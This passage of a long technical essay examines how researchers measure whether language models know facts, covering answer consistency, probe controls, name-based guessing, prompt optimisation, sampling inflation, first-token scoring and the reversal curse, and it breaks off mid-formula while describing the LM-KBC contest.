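Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test for this. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They hand-marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, civic responsibility and consistency. To be consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and across wordings.

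The findings are milder than the title suggests. Models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and Full Fact found clear failures of consistency only "in a handful of cases". In one of these, a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other weaknesses recurred, such as giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The test used 22 questions, several chosen for their civic importance, so it cannot establish a general rate of inconsistency.

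Answers can also change from day to day for reasons other than recall. In an earlier trial, begun in February 2026, Full Fact asked Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims shortly before publishing its own fact checks, and again afterwards. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots later corrected themselves, often by citing the new fact check, so they had found a source rather than remembered a fact. Others were wrong both times. For example, two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that this channel differs from what ordinary ChatGPT users see.

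Repeating an identical prompt at least rules out wording as a cause of differing answers. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times* describes a Washington State University study in which ChatGPT judged each statement true or false ten times. It was consistent in about 73 per cent of cases, and it judged several statements true five times and false five times.

But the fact that users see one answer is mainly a reason to care about accuracy. Suppose one model always gets the same 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and another has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right every time it is asked. Someone who asks each question once can expect 60 correct answers from either model. Someone who asks each question eleven times and takes the majority answer still gets 60 from the stable model, but about 75 from the unstable one if its errors are independent. Stability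 is valuable because it lets users rely on earlier checks. If a tester confirms one of the stable model's answers, every later user can rely on it, while a correct answer from the unstable model doesn't guarantee that its next answer to the same question will be correct.

### Failing to recall a name

People also fail to produce facts they know. Someone may be unable to name an actor, recognise the name on hearing it, and recall it without help on another day. We don't say that this person lacked the knowledge in the meantime. If unreliable recall is compatible with knowledge in people, it may be in models as well, and an inconsistent answer would then be a sign of poor access to the knowledge. Faghih and colleagues interpret their results this way. They treat a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge, and they found that letting the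 model paraphrase the question recovers some of the missing answers.

An experiment by Elazar and colleagues supports this reply. They trained the smaller BERT model further to give matching answers to different wordings, using only three relations, including the original language of a work. They then tested it on 25 other relations. The share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2 per cent. Training on the original language of films could hardly have taught BERT where people were born, so it probably held some of those facts already. The consistency objective accounts for only part of the gain, since the same training without it reached 30.9 per cent. When they trained only for matching answers and dropped BERT's usual task of predicting hidden words, consistency rose to 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent, so the model mostly gave the same wrong answer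 to different wordings.

A defender of the second view can answer that the comparison with people is loose. A person who has forgotten a name usually notices and says so, rather than confidently giving a wrong answer such as Madagascar. Once they remember the name, they will also stand by it and reject the alternatives. BERT gives three different answers about Pauw with no indication of which one to trust, and Elazar and colleagues remark that people rarely contradict themselves in this way. The comparison works better for models that decline to answer when recall fails.

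The defender can also accept that a model has stored a fact but deny that the model knows it. WikiProfile makes the same distinction by testing encoding and knowing separately. Much of the disagreement with the first view is then about the meaning of "know", and the two sides can agree on what a given model has stored.

A harder problem for the second view is deciding how reliably a model must state a fact to count as knowing it. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of answering each wording correctly, and the chances are independent, it will get every answer right 95 per cent of the time on a test of five wordings, but only 37 per cent of the time on a test of a hundred. Whether it "knows" the fact would then depend on how many wordings were tested. It seems better to treat reliability as a matter of degree, as the Factual Robustness Score does for changes in temperature, and to report how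 many wordings a model was tested on along with how many it got right.

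## The view that some elicited answers are guesses or come from the method

On the third view, unlike the two above, a correct answer is not always evidence that the model has stored the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) describes a quiz contestant who correctly gives French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. The contestant then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, so the first answer looks like a guess from the name Jean.

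### Guessing from names

The smaller BERT model gave those two answers. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, three other French-speaking actors.

To measure how much such guessing contributed to BERT's LAMA score, Poerner and colleagues removed questions containing names that could give away the answer. They first deleted every question whose subject's name contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12 per cent of all questions and 81 per cent of those about manufacturers. Then, for questions about a person's language, nationality, or place of birth or death, they asked BERT which language, country or city each part of the person's name was common in. For example, they deleted the question about Jean Marais's native language if French was among BERT's top three answers for either "Jean" or "Marais".

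BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 22.3 per cent after the first step and to 20.2 after the second. This fall alone doesn't prove that BERT was guessing, since the deleted facts might have been easier. But Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector computed from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name, and it scored 29.1 per cent on the full set and 28.2 on the reduced one. The remaining questions were about as hard as the full set for a model that couldn't see the names, which suggests that BERT's larger fall came mostly from losing the clues.

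Asking about invented people is a more direct test, because a model can't have stored facts about them. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) put made-up names into ParaRel's templates and looked for answers that stayed among a model's top three in at least five wordings. They found 9,224 such answers from Llama 2 13B, across 2,062 made-up facts. This is a problem for the second view as well as the first, because a guess based on the name, which is the same in every wording, can be perfectly consistent.

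Saynova and colleagues also checked 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had used to study recall in language models. GPT-2 XL completes all of these facts correctly, but the team judged that 510 of its answers probably relied on cues in the name or wording.

Names help less when the answer is a person rather than a language or country. *NameBERT* (2026) examined the 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o got 33.6 per cent of them right, and the mix of nationalities among its wrong names largely matched the mix among the correct ones. GPT-4o may therefore often infer what sort of name to give, although the study compared only totals, not individual questions. Even if it infers the right sort, there are far too many such names for a guess to succeed often.

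### Prompts that favour common answers

A prompt can also suggest an answer by itself. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built WIKI-UNI, a second version of LAMA with the same 41 relations but with every possible answer to a relation equally common. A relation's five most common answers cover 48 per cent of its facts on average in LAMA and 8 per cent in WIKI-UNI. The spread of the larger BERT model's predictions barely changed, with its five most frequent predictions covering 58 per cent of the questions in LAMA and 52 per cent in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

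Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so that BERT's input was only "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers had a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions when the input included the subjects. They call this "guided guessing".

The same bias casts doubt on the argument that LAMA scores are a lower bound because better prompts raise them. To find where people worked, the handwritten prompt "x used to work in y" was right for 11.0 per cent of facts. The prompt "x was born in y" was right for 40.3 per cent, although it asks about something else. With the subject hidden, its answers were much closer to LAMA's overall distribution of workplaces. (People do often work where they were born, so some of the gain may come from real associations with the subject.)

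BERT's answers still depended partly on the subject. Always naming the same object would score about 1.7 per cent on WIKI-UNI, a tenth of BERT's score. WIKI-UNI also contains more uncommon answers, which probably appeared less often in BERT's training data, so fewer lucky guesses may not explain the whole fall in its score.

### Prompts that learn from their training facts

Some researchers search for good prompts automatically, using a set of training facts that doesn't overlap with the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the training facts can still help predict the test answers, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence seems to reveal nothing about where John Donne was born. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a prompt with vectors and adjusts these on 800 facts per relation, without changing BERT's parameters. It raised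 the smaller BERT model's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1 per cent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 per cent.

They then applied OptiPrompt to an untrained network with BERT's architecture and random parameters. It got 19.9 per cent of facts right, compared with 50.8 per cent for the real BERT on the same slightly reduced test set. Nearly all of its correct answers were the most common answer for the relation. For example, Antarctica is the right answer to 72 per cent of LAMA's questions about which continent a place is on. A simple classifier that associated words in the subject's name with answers got 24.6 per cent right overall and 62.0 per cent on questions about manufacturers.

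Subtracting 19.9 from OptiPrompt's score would not give the number of facts BERT holds, because BERT may also have stored many of the predictable ones. Zhong and colleagues instead separated the facts that such controls could predict from the rest:

| Prompt | Correct on 10,546 predictable facts, % | Correct on 23,493 other facts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

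The gain is four times as large on the predictable facts as on the others, so OptiPrompt's overall score overstates how many facts it retrieved from BERT. The smaller gain on the other facts is reasonable evidence that better prompts also retrieve stored facts, although Zhong and colleagues caution that some of these might be predictable in ways they didn't test.

### Classifiers that learn the task

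A probe also has parameters that researchers fit to examples, so it can learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe must memorise which tag belongs to which word. They defined

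selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes scored about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that hidden states may contain information that helps with the random task, in which case a high score on that task is not due entirely to the probe.

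Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes to distinguish three states of the evidence supplied to a model. On four recent models (Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, OLMo 3.1 32B and gpt-oss-20b), the probes were right 82 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent, or chance, with shuffled labels. This is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's, because even a probe that memorises easily will normally score at chance on new examples if its labels were shuffled. Hewitt and Liang's random tags recur in the test data, so such a probe can score well on them.

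*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a more demanding version of this test with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will help the model reach the right answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Neither test concerns closed-book facts, but they show that probes on current models can detect more than the cues their controls test for.

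### How often chance succeeds

Repeated sampling can produce correct answers without any training facts or probe. If each guess has a probability p of being right and the guesses are independent, then

P(at least one correct in k guesses) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a uniform guess among 20 options, p is 0.05, so ten guesses include the right answer 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage for other cases:

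| Equally likely options | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0 | 40.1 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 39.4 | 99.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

If one correct answer in 100 samples is enough, a model that knows only that the answer is one of 20 record labels would seem to know nearly every such fact. Majority vote avoids this problem, because the most frequent of a model's uniform guesses is right 5 per cent of the time, however many samples there are. A list of the most probable tokens is more likely to include the right answer by chance than the same number of samples, because the list has no repeats. Ten different options out of 20 include the right one half the time.

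Models guess some answers more often than others. If half of a model's guesses for an artist's record label are "Columbia", ten samples will almost certainly include the right label for every artist on Columbia, but may never include it for an artist on a small label. Guessing is therefore most likely to succeed when the right answer is a common one for that relation.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the same inflation on reasoning problems and recommends a k between 2 and 32. In *Inside-Out*, at least one of 1,000 samples was correct for 44.3 per cent of questions, while a randomly chosen sample was correct 13.3 per cent of the time. Gekhman and colleagues accept that a model may have been guessing when it generates a correct answer that the probe doesn't pick out.

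### When token probabilities and written answers disagree

Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. But an instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with another word. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "C" 0.04 and "A" 0.02, and after "Sure, the answer is" it gives "A" 0.95. The letter comparison records C, but a user will usually see A.

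Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token answers with written answers on six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the two methods disagreed on between 9 per cent of questions (for Mixtral 8x7B) and 51 per cent (for Llama 2 7B). The written answers were more accurate for every model. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 41.0 per cent by its written answers and 34.9 per cent by its first token. On opinion questions the disagreement reached 66 per cent, partly because models refused to answer in their written responses. The prompt also easily changed the first-token answers. When it included a sample answer, "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for Llama 2 70B about 85 per cent of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

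The mismatch was smaller in the larger Llama models, but tuning can still make first-token probabilities a poor guide to accuracy in a recent model. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma 4 31B to begin its answers to maths questions with different tokens. The tuned version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely less than one in a million, yet it solved the problems about equally often from either. In the base version, accuracy fell from 70 per cent with the most likely token to 55 per cent with the twentieth.

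In a tuned model, a token's rank may mostly reflect how the model tends to start a reply. Measures such as Hits@k can therefore be too low or too high. The right answer may rank low because the model would have started with "The", or high because the prompt makes every word of that type more likely.

### What the safeguards rule out

The four hard-to-guess relations in *Inside-Out* make it harder to succeed by chance or by guessing from names and common answers, but two of them may be easier than they look. For record labels, Zhong and colleagues' untrained network scored 37.5 per cent on LAMA by naming the most common one, though LAMA's version is easier because it includes only single-token answers. Product names often contain the manufacturer, as in the study's example, the Volvo B58, so a probe could learn from other products that an answer repeated from the question is usually right.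 But book titles seldom contain the author's name, and the probe beat the external scores for authors too.

*Inside-Out* also kept the training entities separate from the test entities, which prevents a probe or an optimised prompt from memorising the test facts. Either can still learn regularities that the two sets share, as the untrained network's successes show.

Random-label controls show how much a classifier can memorise if the random labels recur in the test data. They can't reveal a real pattern, such as correct answers being longer or more common, because randomising the labels destroys that pattern too. Detecting it requires a classifier trained only on that cue. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, trains one on short character sequences from the text, without hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also probes the network before it is trained,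 much as Zhong and colleagues did with prompts.

Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic problems and gave a probe only the conclusions. Its score fell from 0.96 to 0.82, still far above chance, which means that much of the signal came from how the conclusions were written. The equivalent test for factual recall would give a probe the candidate answers without the question.

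## Does the form of the question decide what is recalled?

Two questions about the same fact can differ in their wording, in whether examples replace an instruction, in which of the two entities they ask for, and in whether they name the subject or only describe it. Rewording could greatly change the scores of 2019 models, but it hardly changes the average scores of current ones. Asking for the subject instead of the object, however, still lowers a strong model's score by several points.

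### Wording

Petroni and colleagues called their LAMA scores a lower bound because a better sentence might bring out more facts. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tested this by collecting up to 40 sentence patterns for each relation. Some came from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii", from which they kept the connecting words. Others came from translating a pattern into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to pick the best pattern for each relation and to learn weights for combining patterns. The combined score of an answer y was

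score(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ log P(y | subject, patternᵢ)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. One word could matter a great deal. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the pattern about athletes' positions raised BERT's accuracy on that relation by 23 points. Over all relations, the best single patterns raised the smaller BERT model from 31.1 to 34.1 per cent, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, extended the idea with MyriadLAMA, a test with 100 patterns for each of 41 relations. They wrote five patterns per relation by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. The table compares their results for the base version of Llama 3 8B with those for BERT. The first column shows the result for the handwritten pattern for BERT and the average over all patterns for Llama.

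| Model | Ordinary wording, % | Best wording for each relation, % | Right in at least one wording, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 31.1 | 34.1 | 52.6 |
| BERT, larger version | 32.3 | 39.4 | 56.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

If models hold many facts they fail to state, the last column comes closest to what the model has stored. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as an approximate upper limit on the facts in the model. But each fact gets about a hundred chances, and some patterns favour certain answers whatever the subject. To check for this bias, they replaced the subject with filler such as "N/A". The word "science" then had a probability of 53 per cent under the pattern "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements", compared with an average of 8 per cent over the relation's patterns. With that pattern,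 the model may give the right answer for many sciences without using any stored facts about them.

The smaller gains for BERT have a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter score that counts every distinct answer to a relation equally, so a model gains little by naming common answers. With the smaller BERT model, the handwritten patterns and the best single patterns both scored 22.8 per cent on this measure. The best single patterns' three-point gain on the original score came entirely from answers that occur often in the test. The weighted combination still helped, but it added 3.8 points instead of 8.5.

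The last two rows of the table suggest that most of Llama 3 8B's apparent sensitivity to wording came instead from a failure to identify the task or the relation. This may well happen when a base model receives only an instruction, and without examples Llama had only an instruction to predict the hidden word. Four examples from unrelated relations raised its average accuracy from 34 to 52 per cent, four from the same relation raised it to 69, and four that also used the same pattern raised it to 73. With these last examples, the best pattern for each relation was only 5 points better than the average one, compared with 37 points without examples.

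Even with the examples, two wordings of a question got matching answers only 40 per cent of the time. This figure probably understates the model's consistency. If a model is right 73 per cent of the time, then on average it must answer both of two randomly chosen wordings correctly at least 53 per cent of the time (0.727²), so some pairs of correct answers must have been counted as disagreeing. One likely cause is that some questions have several correct answers, such as which instruments John Lennon played.

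For current models, the best evidence on ordinary rewording comes from comparing WikiProfile's source-like and natural wordings. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests of the difference, one for each combination of 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of tasks. About five of the 104 would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and after correcting for this, they found no significant difference. The tests could have missed a difference of a point or two for some models, but not jumps as large as BERT's.

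These results differ less from the older ones than they seem to, because the WikiProfile pipeline discarded ambiguous questions and compared two sensible wordings, whereas the older studies searched many patterns for the best one. Some of the patterns they replaced were stilted, such as "x is affiliated with the y religion". The 104 tests show that a normal change of wording has little effect on average performance, but some unusual wording might still do better.

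They also can't show whether individual facts change. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions in both wordings, with these results:

| | Right in natural wording | Wrong in natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in source-like wording** | 1,400 | 150 |
| **Wrong in source-like wording** | 150 | 300 |

The model scores 77.5 per cent either way, and a test that compares the two sets of grades as a whole finds nothing. Yet 300 facts changed. The measure that Jiang and colleagues called divergence would catch this, because it counts the facts that exactly one of two prompts gets right:

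divergence = facts right under exactly one of the two prompts / all facts

Divergence here is 300/2,000, or 15 per cent. On the view that knowing a fact means stating it reliably, divergence is the figure that matters, and equal averages don't show whether a model is reliable. The results of Faghih and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, described above, suggest that such changes occur in recent models, though for GPT-5 only on a minority of facts.

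### Examples in place of a question

If a model can misread an instruction, one remedy is to drop the instruction. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, had another reason for doing so, which is that a search for good prompts can smuggle in hints. Jiang and colleagues had found that "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y", but the word "elected" also rules out posts such as professor. The method that Wu and colleagues call zero-prompt contains no words about the relation:

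1. Choose a relation, such as year of birth, and draw 50 known facts.
2. Write each fact as its subject followed by its object, separated by spaces.
3. Add the subject of the fact to test.
4. Let the model continue, and count the answer as correct if the true object appears in the next few tokens.

Given the shortened input "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", a model that can recall Einstein's birth year should continue with 1879. An alternative to step 4 doesn't depend on how the model formats its answer. It computes the probability of the true object and of 99 other objects of the same relation, and counts the fact as known if the true object has the highest probability. A random choice would be right 1 per cent of the time.

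When a prompt contains only names and years, the examples have to convey which question is being asked, as Wu and colleagues showed in a small demonstration with Llama 2 7B. After one pair, Einstein and 1879, the model followed the name of the physicist Peter Grünberg with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. After four correct pairs of Nobel laureates and their birth years, it gave 1939, his birth year. When three of the four years were false, it went back to 2007. But false years did no harm when the prompt included the words "was born in". Examples with wrong answers can thus still help a model, but only where the wording already states the relation.

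A larger test on Mistral 7B gave similar results. In a list of 200 laureates paired with years, the probability of the correct year levelled off at about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people hardly affected the pairs around them, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong years considerably lowered the probabilities for neighbouring pairs.

The main comparison used four open models and 12 relations, with handwritten and Wikipedia-derived prompts from the collection by Jiang and colleagues:

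| Input | Accuracy when the model writes the answer | Accuracy among 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from Wikipedia | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Subject and object pairs | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The advantage of the pairs over handwritten prompts falls from 16 points to 7 when the model only has to rank options, so more than half of it came from getting the model to answer in the expected form. The remaining 7 points modestly support the view that models hold facts they fail to state. The pairs came with 50 examples and the prompts with none, so this gain can't be attributed to leaving out words. For facts about which network first broadcast a programme, Wu and colleagues kept the examples but put the words back between subject and object. Some models did about as well as they had with the pairs, and others did slightly worse.

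Fifty examples also show a model what kind of answer to give and which answers are common. The 100-option test doesn't remove this help, and one of its results suggests that guessing contributes a good deal to the scores. Pythia 70M, with only 70 million parameters, chose the right object 33 per cent of the time over the full set of 50 relations. So small a model is unlikely to have stored a third of these facts, and it could often have succeeded by naming a common answer or following a hint in the subject's name. Running the same lists with invented subjects, as Saynova and colleagues did with sentence templates, would show how often the method produces a confident answer when there is no fact to recall.

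Wu and colleagues also question what a correct answer shows. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it relates Berlin to Germany as it relates Paris to France. This doesn't show that it connects that relation with the word "capital". A direct question tests for that connection but not for the parallel with France. Anyone who thinks knowledge must hold across contexts would want a model to pass both tests.

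### Turning the question round

A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A", a failure named in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). This makes reverse questions far harder for language models than anyone would expect them to be for a person.

They trained GPT-3 further on facts about invented celebrities. For one group, every sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another group, the description came first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and that random pairing kept the facts from matching or contradicting anything in the model's original training. Each group had 30 facts in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The largest version of GPT-3 then answered new questions with greedy decoding:

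| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same order, % correct | Question in the reverse order, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

(The 50 per cent is partly an artefact, since reproducing a description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.)

Berglund and colleagues tried several remedies without success, including larger datasets, other model sizes and extra facts that appeared in both orders. They also found that, given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This corresponds to a K of about 0.5, the level of chance, on the measure from *Inside-Out* with output probability as the score.

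This result fits poorly with a simple version of either of the first two views. The model has clearly stored something, because when given a name it can produce a description that exists nowhere else. But when it is given the description, the correct name isn't ranked just below the top answer, so this failure differs from the Volvo B58 case, where a probe could find the right company. Saying that the model either has or lacks the fact is too coarse, because it can recall the link in only one direction. On the view that knowledge requires stable answers, the model doesn't know the fact, but this conclusion hides how well it does when given the name. Guessing explains very little in this experiment, since the facts are arbitrary.

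The likely cause is that next-token prediction trains a model to produce the second half of a sentence from the first, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. GLM, which was trained partly to fill gaps using the text on both sides, reached about 80 per cent on a reversed task where Llama scored 0, and a change to Llama's training objective raised its accuracy by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by training on each text a second time in reverse order, with the names of entities left intact.

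Real facts are different because other documents may state them the other way round. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent in 79 per cent of cases. They then asked it for the child in each of the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs, and it named the right one for only 33 per cent. For example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The 33 per cent figure overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, because it counts a pair as correct if any of ten attempts was right.

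The two percentages have different bases, because the 33 per cent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs, the comparison is between 100 and 33 per cent. Berglund and colleagues call the evidence tentative, since they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data and the model might have learned to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama 1 base models, which had not been trained to avoid such questions, showed the same asymmetry.

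The gap is much smaller in the more recent WikiProfile results. GPT-5 without thinking recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the question was direct and 74.0 per cent when it was reverse. All but one of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse on reverse questions. WikiProfile includes a fact only if its reverse question has a single clear answer. Many such facts probably appear in both orders somewhere in the training data, whereas few texts begin with a celebrity's mother, so the smaller gap doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse what they read.

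The difference goes in both directions. About 65 per cent of the facts GPT-5 encoded passed all four questions, two direct and two reverse. If the rates of 82.9 per cent for direct questions and 74.0 per cent for reverse questions count only facts that passed both wordings, then GPT-5 recalled about 18 per cent of the encoded facts only directly and about 9 per cent only in reverse. A test with only direct questions would miss that 9 per cent.

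### Recognising an answer and producing it

In WikiProfile's multiple-choice test, which gave models four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it when the question's direction doesn't match the training text.

The result is good evidence that the facts are stored, but it doesn't establish an association in both directions, because a multiple-choice question names both entities. The reverse question about the Boardwalk, for example, lists Oasis among four bands. A model that had only learned to go from Oasis to the Boardwalk could still answer it by recalling where each band first played and choosing the band that matches. Berglund and colleagues found that models reverse a statement without trouble when it appears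 in the prompt, so the final matching step should be easy.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment could train a model on invented facts in one order only, as Berglund and colleagues did, and then give it multiple-choice reverse questions. Success would show that recognition can work through the direct link alone. If the model failed, the success on WikiProfile would more likely come from having seen both orders.

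The model may also pick the right option without having the fact. It could do this more plausibly by elimination than by blind guessing, since a model that chose at random each time would get more than half of eight attempts right on fewer than 3 per cent of questions. WikiProfile's wrong options match the right one in type and theme, but someone who knows that the Boardwalk was in Manchester can still rule out every band from elsewhere. The direct and reverse versions also need different wrong options, and the two sets may not be equally hard to eliminate. This could be why reverse questions were easier for nine models. An association that worked equally well in both directions would not by itself explain that difference.

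So when the options are hard to tell apart, recognising the right answer can show that a model has stored the fact, which supports the view that models hold more than they state. But recognising an answer and producing it are different abilities. Recognition helps a user who already has a shortlist of bands, but a user who has never heard of Oasis can't offer it as an option. If the standard is stating facts reliably, a model that only recognises the answer still fails the question most people would ask, which doesn't include options.

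### Naming or describing the subject

A question can keep its direction but be harder for the model to answer if it describes the subject instead of naming it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions about facts on which sources disagree. Each question has at least two verified answers. One question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. Its counterpart asks for the birth date of the Albanian-born nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity and won the 1979 Nobel Peace Prize.

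Pan and colleagues drew the questions from web documents that a quality filter had rejected, reasoning that model developers are less likely to repeat such documents in training. After Qwen3.6 27B labelled each document's topic, they paired documents that shared a topic or mentioned the same entity. The same model then judged whether the two documents agreed on a specific fact, contradicted each other or dealt with different matters. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 contradictions, one with a name and one with clues for each. One check compared the answers with the source documents, and a second searched the web for independent support. Human reviewers then rejected questions that had mismatched entities or gave away their answers, and in all, most of the questions were removed.

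A model's recall counts as complete only if it states every verified answer and nothing that contradicts them, and as partial if it states some of them. The prompt asks for all the values the model remembers when reputable sources differ. Complete recall therefore tests whether a model remembers what sources report, which may include errors or confusions. Models that gave both birth dates for Mother Teresa, for example, typically explained that the 27th was the day of her baptism. Under these rules the strongest model, Kimi K3, had complete recall on 52.4 per cent of the questions and partial recall on 45.3 per cent, and it failed on 2.4 per cent.

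Naming the subject in the question, rather than describing it with clues, made almost no difference to recall. Across eight frontier models, complete recall was 0.65 percentage points higher with names (95 per cent confidence interval −1.05 to 2.31, p = 0.47). Four models did better with names and four with clues. This is stronger than failing to find a difference, because the interval makes an average penalty for clues of more than about two points unlikely.

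This seems compatible with the reversal curse. A model has to identify the person from a description before it can recall a date, but the descriptions use what the subjects are best known for. Many texts mention the Missionaries of Charity and then Mother Teresa, while very few mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then Tom Cruise. Pan and colleagues also left reasoning on by default, so most models could work out the name first and then use it to recall the date. The clues may provide extra context that helps a model recall the fact, which could offset the difficulty of identifying the subject. The result may therefore not apply to answers without reasoning or to people known for only one thing.

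The 1,094 questions also come from only 402 separate disagreements, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,094 unrelated questions would. And an average difference near zero can again hide facts that a model recalls in one form but not the other. The comparison does support the view that models store facts, by giving evidence that they can access those facts without seeing the subject's name in the question. It also weakens the suspicion that models guess from names. BERT often inferred a person's language from the sound of a name, but the scores here stayed the same when the question omitted the name and so gave no such hint at the start. This is weaker evidence than it would be for questions about languages, because the name "Mother Teresa" gives little hint of a date in August.

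## Does instruction tuning erase facts or make them harder to reach?

In the preliminary test by Khalil and Mourad, the base version of Gemma 3 27B gave the right area for 88 of 100 places, and the instruction-tuned version did so for 59. They call this loss the instruction tax and conclude that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". But tuning could also make a right answer less likely to appear while leaving the fact in the parameters.

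### The contest and the two systems

Khalil and Mourad built their system for LM-KBC, a contest in extracting knowledge base entries from language models. The rules of the fifth edition, published by the workshop AKBC (2026), ask for every correct object of a given subject and relation. There are six relations: a country's land borders, a person's city of death, a venue's capacity, an award's winners, a company's stock exchanges and a place's area. Entrants may use open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but they may not search the web or train the models further. Each question gets the score

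F1 = 2T / (|S| + |G|)

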